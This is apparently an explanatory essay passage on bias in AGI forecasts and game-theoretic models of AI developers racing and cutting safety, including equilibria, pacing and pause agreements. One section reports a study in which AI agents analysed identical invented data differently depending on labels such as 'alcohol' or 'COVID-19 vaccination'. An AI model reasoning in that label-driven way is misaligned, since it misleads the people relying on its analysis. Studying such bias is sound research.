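One possible test of bias is whether a forecaster responds equally to good and bad news, but comparing changes in percentage points can be misleading. In the table above, the neutral expert's "yes" and "no" are equally strong evidence, yet "yes" raises the minister's estimate by 30 percentage points and "no" lowers it by only 14. A critic who compared the two changes would accuse her of wanting AGI to come soon. The symmetry appears only in the odds, which start at 1 to 4 and become either four times as high (1 to 1) or a quarter as high (1 to 16).

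Prior beliefs also make motivated reasoning hard to detect. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gives the example of an analyst with strong confidence in American elections, who could reasonably be more suspicious of a report of fraud than a less confident colleague. The two might reach different conclusions from the same report even if both wanted only to be accurate. A researcher therefore has to see how the analysts worked, for instance whether they kept searching only when they disliked the first result.

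A long series of revisions in one direction can also look suspicious, because a forecaster who can predict her next revision should already have made it. Three of the AI Futures Project's updates in 2026 moved its dates earlier, but three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way.

Comparing a person's private and public forecasts can show that he misstated his view for strategic reasons, but it can't reveal wishful thinking, because someone who has deceived himself will give the same date in private. Private audiences can also have money at stake. The investors who received Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast presumably wanted to hear that his fund's bets on AI were sound.

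Bets add a financial penalty for false beliefs, but someone who sincerely believes his own wishful forecast will be willing to bet on it. Paying card players for accuracy did little to reduce their bias. A bet on AGI also needs a definition of AGI that both parties accept. In a bet on catastrophe, a pessimist who wins will not be alive to collect, so her opponent has to pay her in advance.

Suppose a skeptic gives $100 now to someone who fears an AI catastrophe, and she agrees to repay a larger sum in four years if humanity survives. At 5 percent interest, the $100 would grow to about $122. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, she expects to repay only 80 percent of the time, so she breaks even at about $152. But someone with no fear of AI might accept the same terms if he needed cash and would otherwise have to borrow at 11 percent. The terms people accept therefore depend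 on their finances as well as their beliefs.

A change of job gives better evidence about motive. If an employee left an AI company, sold her shares, and soon added ten years to her AGI forecast, her stake may have biased the earlier forecast. But she may have left because she had already changed her mind. She would also have lost access to the company's unreleased models, and her new employer might prefer a late date. Forecasts from people who lost their jobs in general layoffs would be more informative, because their opinions about AGI did not cause them to leave.

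### Would machines be fairer judges?

An AI forecaster may not be a good substitute for the neutral expert, even though it owns no shares and has no career to protect. AI companies build the models and train them on text written by people with their own hopes and fears. A model can also hold strong beliefs without having any stake.

Yang tested four AI agents, programs that can write and run their own code, on invented data. In one task, they had to judge whether an attacker was more likely than not to win a decisive victory in a conflict in 2028. The agents generally gave a higher probability when the data were labeled Turkey and Cyprus than when the same data were labeled China and Taiwan. This matched most of the agents' prior beliefs. It is not necessarily a fault, because knowledge of the real countries is relevant to the question.

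A medical task gave stronger evidence of bias. The agents examined 20,000 invented patient records to see whether an exposure caused throat cancer. In the first version, the exposure did cause cancer, but an agent could hide much of the effect by wrongly adjusting for things measured after the exposure, such as follow-up visits. Three of the four agents found the harm when the exposure was labeled "alcohol" but usually missed it when the exposure was labeled "COVID-19 vaccination".

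Yang then changed the data so that the exposure was harmless but the same wrong adjustment made it look harmful. The three agents, which had been more likely to end their analysis with the wrong adjustment when the exposure was labeled vaccination, were now more likely to do so when it was labeled alcohol. A fixed opinion about the right method for each substance could not easily explain this switch. The fourth agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not show this pattern, and its yes-or-no conclusions hardly changed with the label in two of the three subjects tested.

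Clearer instructions helped one of the biased agents, GLM-5.2. At first it found the vaccine harmful in 12 percent of runs and alcohol harmful in 100 percent. When the instructions explained which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure, it found the vaccine harmful in 46 percent of runs.

Yang calls this only suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, and uses the term to mean protecting an existing belief, whether or not anyone wants it to be true. If agents with no known stake treat evidence this unevenly, then a test that found an executive doing the same would show that he is attached to his belief, but not that his shares are the reason.

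An unbiased forecaster can still be bad at forecasting. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on questions drawn from 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4, the newest of the six, correctly chose the method behind an advance from four options 79 percent of the time. But it was right only 49 percent of the time about whether a result would appear by a given date, and answering "no" to every such question would have scored 57 percent. Newer models may do better.

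All six models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and almost three years for the much older GPT-4o. But the test included only advances that had already happened by March 2026, which would make even an unbiased forecaster look too cautious, so these errors don't show that models will date AGI too late as well. Suppose that ten discoveries arrive one a year for ten years, and a forecaster who cannot tell them apart predicts year five for each. Someone who checks after three years will find three discoveries, all earlier than predicted. The test leaves out the other seven, most of which will come later than predicted.

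Models may be more useful for checking consistency. A researcher could give a model the same record of technical progress twice, once labelled as AI and once as battery design, and see whether its forecast changes. She could also remove forecasters' names and employers before asking a model to compare their arguments. A model that passed both checks could still be wrong about AGI, but the researcher would know it hadn't simply reacted to a label or a name.

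## Why competition could lead developers to cut safety

Even an unbiased forecaster could advise an AI company to take a serious risk. A company with rivals may gain by hurrying, even though everyone, including the company, would be better off if nobody hurried.

### The argument and its critics

The argument that racing raises the risk of catastrophe has four premises:

1. Being first to build advanced AI is worth much more than being second.
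2. Safety work takes time, or uses money and computing power that would otherwise bring the system sooner.
3. The harm from an accident falls on everyone, not only on the developer that caused it.
4. Developers cannot bind one another to a safety standard.

Suppose two equally advanced companies each plan six months of safety tests. If one cuts its tests to five months, it will probably finish first. The risk of an accident goes up, but other people will bear most of the harm. The second company expects this and cuts its own tests too. Neither is now ahead, but both are building more dangerous systems. Each would like to return to six months if the other did, but neither can make the other do so. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, call this a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

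Shared harm also means that a careful company cannot protect itself from a careless rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally and so doesn't affect any competitor's decision about whether to wait, however severe it would be. This reasoning holds if someone is bound to deploy the system anyway, but a company whose own restraint would lower the risk still has a reason to wait.

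Each premise has critics. Askell and colleagues doubt that being first is always so valuable. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the law to become clear, and some business research finds that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Speed does seem profitable in today's AI industry. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), points out that companies recoup much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. But a lead that lasts only months also limits how much being first is worth.

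The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether safety slows a company down and whether others must bear the cost of its accidents. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that American steamboat, meatpacking and mining companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. They see even less reason for a race between countries, since a country that regulates AI badly will suffer most of the accidents itself. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. Their argument excludes military AI. It also doesn't cover a system that escapes human control and does damage everywhere, which they consider speculative.

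Rivals may also be able to restrain one another through agreements. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a pact, sometimes self-enforcing, in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would encourage secrecy and make cooperation on safety research much harder.

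### The Racing to the Precipice model

A year after testing the Maes-Garreau law, Stuart Armstrong helped to turn the argument into mathematics. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents its skill and resources. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is

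c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions make no difference, because only the first AI matters.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here, e is the team's enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

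Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the equilibrium depends on the leader's advantage in capability, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. The laggard would then win and expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it let the leader win, it would expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

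s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to

s > Δ/e

The leader can raise its safety to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, before the laggard has a reason to overtake. Going lower would only make the leader's own AI more likely to fail, so its equilibrium safety is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is at least as large as e.

The laggard's choice of safety level stops the leader from taking more care. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the laggard's safety is (1 − e) times the leader's. When the lead is smaller than e, this gives both teams the same score. If ties go to the more capable team, the leader wins, but it would lose if it were any safer.

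### A small lead and a large lead

Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.125, so the chance of disaster is 87.5 percent. If it chose 0.5 instead, the laggard could cut its own safety level to just under 0.4, win, and raise its expected payoff from 0.1 to about 0.4. With a lead of 0.6, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25 percent. With a lead of 0.8 or more, it can be completely safe.

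In the close race, the leader's expected payoff is 0.125 and the laggard's is 0.025. If both teams had chosen complete safety, the leader would still have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.2, eight times higher for each team. But without a binding agreement they cannot sustain complete safety, because the laggard could cut its safety level to just under 0.9, overtake the leader and raise its expected payoff from 0.2 to about 0.9.

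Payoffs in this model never fall below zero, so nobody races at a loss. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which, once the market passes a certain size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

A large lead may be less reassuring when rivals are very hostile. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model countries that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger lead in that model reduces the risk when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a larger lead never makes the leader less safe.

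### Enmity, capability and the number of teams

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so a larger µ makes capability matter more compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by skipping precautions. If µ is 10, skipping them seldom changes the winner.

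With n teams, the average gap between the best two is µ/(n + 1). When everyone's capability is public and µ is less than e, dividing this gap by e gives the winner's average safety, so the average chance of disaster is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1))

Armstrong and colleagues model a race between AI teams that know each other's capabilities. The risk of disaster depends partly on enmity, which is how bad each team thinks it would be for a rival to win (1 means as bad as a disaster), and on µ, which is how much capability matters relative to risk-taking in winning the race. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 0.5, the average risk is 83 percent. Halving enmity or doubling µ reduces it to 67 percent, while having five teams instead of two increases it to 92 percent. As µ approaches zero, so do the teams' precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest favouring technical approaches in which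 risk-taking brings little advantage, building trust between teams, and encouraging them to merge.

Enmity depends on how bad a disaster would be as well as on how much a team dislikes its rival. Suppose an executive values her own company's success at 100, a rival's success at 90 and human extinction at −900. She values a rival's success 10 points less than her own and extinction 1,000 points less, so her enmity is 0.01, and a lead of 0.01 would be enough for complete safety. The alarming results above therefore require decision-makers who think losing to a rival is nearly as bad as a disaster. An executive might think so if she expected the rival to become a dictator, but it is harder to see why she would if she expected only to lose market share.

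More competitors usually increase the danger in other models too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) reaches a similar result when each new lab brings its own computing power. In his calibration, the chance that racing labs cause a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because he fitted the model to the 75 percent figure, which he took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

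### Why knowing more can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* finds, surprisingly, that teams can become more dangerous when they learn how capable they are. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en). If a team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1). If everyone's capability is public, the winner chooses Δ/e. Safety is capped at 1 in every case. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

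| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the second row, two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability both choose complete safety. A team would gain by lowering its safety only if the race were close, which it cannot know. If each team learns its own capability, a team with a capability of 0.5 realises that it is weak and lowers its safety to 0.25. It will rarely win, so it will rarely suffer from its low safety, but lower safety still improves its chances of winning. A strong team would want to be safer, but it was already completely safe, so the information only increases the danger.

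If teams also learn their rivals' capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Two excellent teams will take few risks if each knows only its own capability, but enormous risks if they discover that they are evenly matched. When capability matters a lot, two teams are much more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 10, the risk is 1.3 percent if teams know only their own capability and 9.7 percent if they know both. Doubling µ cuts the first risk to about a quarter of its value, but the second only to about half.

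Knowing rivals' capabilities can also reduce the risk. In the third row of the table, the risk falls from 56 to 42 percent, because a team that discovers it has a comfortable lead can be safer. Adding teams can also lower the risk rather than raise it. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, the risk when teams know only their own capability is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

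Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect the outcome. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety does little to improve a team's chances, so even close rivals have less reason to do it. In their main example, making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only if a score advantage of 0.1 gives a team at least about a 65 percent chance of winning; otherwise, it is safer. It is still at least as safe for teams to know no one's capability, including their own, as for each to know only its own.

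Real rivals usually know something about each other, but they can be badly wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production in the late 1950s, hoping that the United States would give up. American planners believed they were behind and built faster. When they discovered the mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have slowed that race, but a case chosen to illustrate a model cannot show how often this happens.

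Sharing research findings has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. In Gan's model, labs stop racing if they publish every finding immediately, because none of them can get ahead and each bears the full risk that its research adds. In Armstrong's model, making all teams equally capable would be disastrous, since they could still win by skimping on safety. In practice, the effect of publication would probably fall between these two results. Gan points out that labs would publish late or keep some findings private, which would bring back part of the race.

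### One prize and one decision

The founding model has one winner, but the losers can share in the winner's success if their enmity is low. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use this to study a proposal that AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner pledges a share τ of the prize, and the companies consider the donations d times as bad as a disaster, enmity is multiplied by

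(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

If companies pledge half the prize and d is 0.4, an enmity of 0.8 falls to 0.5. A leader who is ahead by 0.6 can now be completely safe, but one who is ahead by 0.1 only raises its safety from 0.125 to 0.2. Making that close race completely safe would require a pledge of about 92 percent. The companies would also have to trust the winner to pay, even though it might be powerful enough to ignore the courts.

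In Gan's model, much of the danger comes from combining a large prize with shared harm. With three labs, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. It would fall to 12 percent if the prize no longer depended on speed, and to 33 percent if the labs still competed for the prize but each took full account of the danger from its own research. A common speed limit chosen in the labs' joint interest would reduce it to 6 percent. If either premise is wrong, then, the danger is much smaller, at least in this model. Other models change the same assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) varies how much the winner gains, and *To regulate or not* (2019) makes the risk fall only on the player that ignores safety.

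The original model underestimates the risk because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that if the loser's tests are also dangerous, both sides take less care, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

Choosing a safety level only once is also unrealistic. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model, one reader objected that a lab might become much more careful once its leaders believed their work could soon threaten humanity. If so, learning that it was highly capable could make a lab safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals can keep adjusting their speed, so they can respond to each other's restraint.

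Finally, the model assumes that all teams agree on the risk. Suppose instead that the laggard in the earlier example, 0.6 behind, thinks the leader's precautions are only half as effective as the leader believes. The laggard then has less to lose by overtaking, so the leader must lower its safety from 0.75 to about 0.67 to stay ahead. This raises the chance of disaster from 25 to 33 percent, even if the leader is right about its precautions.

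### When safety helps a company win

In the founding model, safety only slows a team down. But customers may prefer a safe system, and some safety work makes a system function better. Suppose these benefits give back a fraction b of the score that safety costs. A team's score is then

c − (1 − b)s

and the laggard has to give up more safety to overtake the leader. The same derivation as before gives the leader a safety level of Δ/((1 − b)e). With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.1, its safety is 0.125 when b is 0 and 0.25 when b is 0.5. When b reaches 0.875, the leader can be completely safe. If b is more than 1, safety improves a team's score and the conflict disappears.

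Narayanan and Kapoor use four self-driving car companies as an example. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety record of the four. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety contributed to Waymo's success. Four companies are too few to establish this, though, and regulators imposed part of the penalty for carelessness because they could revoke a licence.

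They also point out that alignment work, which trains a model to do what its developers and users intend, has done much to make language models commercially usable. A chatbot that ignores instructions or insults its users will not sell. The premise that safety slows a company down may therefore be false for this kind of safety work.

Customers can't reward safety they can't see. Askell and colleagues expect buyers to know little about the risks of complex AI systems, just as passengers can't check the software in an aircraft. Many of the people harmed may not be customers. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, social media companies faced less pressure than carmakers, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. In the formula, b could be high for preventing everyday mistakes and close to zero for preventing a rare loss of control, so a company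 might spend heavily on the first and neglect the second.

Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, but Askell and colleagues think that regulation, lawsuits and lost sales make it unprofitable to save time by releasing unsafe drugs. Similar penalties could make AI companies more careful. They would work less well against the worst accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to make it pay.

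## When self-interested rivals would slow down

A company that caused a global catastrophe would lose its own future profits, even if no court survived to punish it. That could be reason enough to slow down if its rivals did too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Economists and philosophers have recently modelled whether purely self-interested rivals could restrain one another anyway, and have reached very different conclusions.

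### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which followed in September, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each set their speed of development at any time, anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm gains one unit of capability for each year at full speed. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, and their progress sets a capability threshold. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

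Each unit of capability raises a firm's profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. If both firms race at full speed, each firm's profit grows at α − β a year. If both pace themselves along the threshold, each firm's profit grows at only g(α − β), but they face no danger.

The simplest case has the same hazard rate, λ, everywhere above the threshold. An income that starts at 1 a year and grows at a rate k is worth 1/(r − k) today, where r is the rate at which the firm discounts the future. Joint pacing is therefore worth

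1/(r − g(α − β))

In a race, a firm receives each year's profit only if no disaster has happened by then, so the hazard works like extra discounting. Joint racing is worth

1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which means that

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that firms give up by pacing. Suppose g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04 a year. Profits grow by 4 percent a year in a race and by 2 percent under pacing, so the firms prefer pacing if the hazard is above 2 percent a year. With a discount rate of 6 percent, pacing is worth 25 years of current profit, while racing is worth 33 years if the hazard is 1 percent and 20 years if it is 3 percent.

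A 2 percent annual chance of disaster is a large risk to accept for two extra percentage points of growth. Even at 1 percent a year, the chance of disaster is about 10 percent within ten years and 39 percent within fifty, and firms that race forever are certain to cause one eventually. They race anyway because they consider only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

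Faster progress in safety lowers the hazard above which firms would prefer pacing, because pacing then reduces growth by less. If g were 0.9, that threshold would be 0.4 percent a year.

### Why firms may race when both would rather pace

Even if both firms prefer joint pacing, neither can bring it about alone. Suppose a firm with a small lead has just reached the threshold, and its rival will race whatever the leader does. If the leader slows to g for a while, it avoids the hazard but gives up growth of (1 − g)α. Under joint pacing, the rival's restraint would make up for part of that loss, but here the rival doesn't slow down. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if λ is greater than (1 − g)α. If α is 0.10, this second cutoff is 5 percent a year.

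| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Race |
| 2–5% a year | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 5% a year | Pace, if they are close enough to the threshold |

Between 2 and 5 percent, two firms that expect each other to race will race, although both would do better by pacing. They can avoid this if each paces as long as the other does and races forever once the other speeds up. The threat to race is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival who races.

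A late agreement may not hold, because systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. With a hazard of 3 percent and the other numbers unchanged, two equally capable firms prefer to pause only if they are less than about 2.5 units above the threshold, a gap that safety would need five years to close. If they are further above it, five or more years of danger without growth is worse for them than racing on. Firms that would willingly have paced from the start might therefore refuse to pause after a few years of racing.

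### Hidden progress

The threat that a rival will race in response deters a firm from speeding up only if the rival would notice. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability earns nothing, poses no danger and stays invisible to the rival. A firm that secretly switches to full speed builds up a lead of (1 − g) units for each year of the lag, and keeps that lead after the rival starts to race too.

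A longer lag makes cheating more tempting, but how much this matters depends on the hazard. With the numbers above and a hazard of 3 percent, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about nine years, far longer than a company is likely to hide a model. At 2.1 percent, they can sustain it only with a lag of up to ten months. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Below 2 percent they race even without secrecy, and above 5 percent they can sustain pacing however long the lag.

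Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress. Such tracking would help only if rivals learned what the evaluator found. A rival that cannot see the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report still has to wait for the next release.

### What a firm needs to know before it stops

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can never restart development once they stop. The danger comes from pushing the technology forward, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither carries the technology past the point at which a firm would want to stop even if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

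If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster occurs, because a firm that stops loses ground to a rival that hasn't yet noticed. In one numerical example, this can happen only if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. That example assumes an extreme hazard, with a disaster expected after about a year of racing, which gives firms a strong reason to stop. Even so, the result suggests that a delay of a few months would not by itself keep two rational firms racing.

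Mistrust is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each firm suspects that the other might keep racing whatever happens. One firm could stop first and hope that its rival follows. This is more attractive if firms learn of each other's actions quickly, because a rational rival would then follow sooner. Both firms could instead stop on an agreed date, but learning quickly can undermine that plan, since each firm loses little by continuing briefly to check that the other has stopped.

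Better monitoring can therefore make things worse before it makes them better. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, the firms can stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between roughly seven months and 2.3 years, they always race to disaster. If it takes less than that, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Trust this low is enough only because the hazard is so high, but the same problem could arise with more realistic numbers.

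### When the shared loss cancels out

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which even the worst shared catastrophe deters nobody, is much bleaker. Two rivals can each deploy AGI, at a cost of I. With probability π the system is safe, and whoever deployed it wins a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each rival D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

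first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I. The expected loss from catastrophe is part of both payoffs, so it cancels out. Suppose π is 0.8, V is 30, D is 100 and I is 10. The first rival expects to lose 6 and the second expects to lose 20, so each hurries to be first even though it expects to lose by deploying. If D were 1,000, the expected losses would be 186 and 200, and going first would still be better by 14. Tan calls the range of prizes for which rivals race at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

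If neither rival deployed, though, both would get 0. Tan leaves this outcome out of the comparison because he assumes the race is already under way and a rival will deploy if the firm waits. He contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back its missiles can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war makes it more reluctant to strike. He also assumes the system is equally likely to be safe whoever deploys it, although a firm that held back might give its rival time for more safety tests.

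*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, shows how the same loss can deter both rivals. It concerns two states that want superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at virtually all economically relevant work. Each state either pauses to make its system completely safe or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is a gain of 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C, which can be greater than 1. In Armstrong and colleagues' founding model, by contrast, the most hostile team considered a disaster no worse than a rival's victory.

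A simplified version makes the difference from Tan's model clear. Assume that the loser gets nothing, that a racing state always beats a pausing one, and that states making the same choice are equally likely to win. One state's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| State races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival races, the state faces the same expected loss of 0.15C whatever it does, so it races too, as in Tan's model. If the rival pauses, the state creates the danger by racing. It then prefers to pause if C is above about 2.3, meaning that a catastrophe would be more than 2.3 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Above that threshold, a mutual pause is stable, but so is a mutual race, and the states must trust each other to reach the better outcome. Below it, both states race.

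In Roussel and colleagues' full model, the states can be unequal, and the stronger one may win even if it pauses. A leader that fears catastrophe may pause alone, while its weaker rival sees a chance to overtake it and races. If the catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier, and so does moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

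Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite open letters and opinion polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. These letters and polls are weak evidence about C because they show how many people are worried, but not how heads of state would weigh a catastrophe against falling behind a rival power.

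### Three labs and one prize

In Gan's model, labs compete for a commercial prize, and each chooses one speed for the whole race. In his illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common speed limit chosen in the labs' joint interest would lengthen this to 69 months.

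To explain the gap, Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly hazard rates added together, which comes to about 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Labs acting jointly would accept a month's delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard by 0.0025, since discounting makes a month's delay cost them that much. A racing lab requires a reduction 33 times as large:

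3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 = 0.0825

The multiplication by three is needed because the three labs share the harm, so each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The 0.075 arises because a lab that waits a month is less likely to win the prize.

The prize seems to explain nearly everything partly because of Gan's method. He assumed that racing labs use half of their computing power to make AI more capable, then chose how much a head start helps a lab so that the model would produce that figure. The prize therefore had to account for whatever part of the figure discounting and shared harm could not explain.

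The prize's share of the risk also depends on which of the two causes is removed first. The common limit lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the competition for the prize accounts for 91 percent of that reduction if it comes first, but only 39 percent if the labs already take full account of the danger from their own research. The average of the two figures is 65 percent, and it drops to 44 percent if Gan assumes that full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75. Because the two causes reinforce each other, it makes little sense to ask which one is responsible.

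In this model, if one lab slows to the common limit by itself, its rivals reduce capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 57 percent. The common limit leaves just 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research. If governments would accept no more than a year's delay, the best common limit would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

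Gan applies the model to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit speed, so he concludes that it won't slow the race. Audits might still lead labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The drop would be larger if the labs did not respond by racing faster. Adding a common speed limit to the same safety effort would lower the chance to 4 percent.

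Audits could also help in a way that Gan's model excludes. The labs in his model never observe and respond to one another's choices, so no lab can reward a rival for restraint or punish it for speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, an audit that revealed a firm's internal progress would make pacing easier to sustain. The accord probably won't have this effect as it stands because, as Gan notes, it doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find.

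A race with more firms is more dangerous in both Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model and Gan's. In Gan's model, a lab will delay by a month only if that reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.050 when there are two labs, 0.083 when there are three, and 0.106 when there are four. If each new lab also adds a danger of its own, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, any number of firms can stop in time if each sees immediately when another stops.

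### Which assumptions divide the models

| Model | Can rivals respond to each other? | Can one rival reduce the danger by holding back? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Yes, by changing speed | Yes, if it is ahead or its rival follows | Pacing is possible above a certain hazard |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Yes, by stopping for good | Yes, if its rival notices and stops | Firms stop if they have enough trust and information |
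| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | No | No | Rivals race however bad the catastrophe |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | No | Yes, if its rival also pauses or it is far enough ahead | A mutual pause is possible if the catastrophe is bad enough |
| Gan | No | Partly | Labs race much faster than is in their joint interest |

The rivals share the loss in all five models, but only Tan's rivals ignore it, because neither can do anything to prevent it. The size of the loss matters as soon as restraint has some effect. In the worked example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms race if the hazard is 1 percent a year. Suppose the people who run the firms would also lose something personal in a disaster, such as their lives. If they valued that loss at more than about 58 years of their firm's current profit, they would prefer joint pacing. The same extra loss would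 change nothing in Tan's model.

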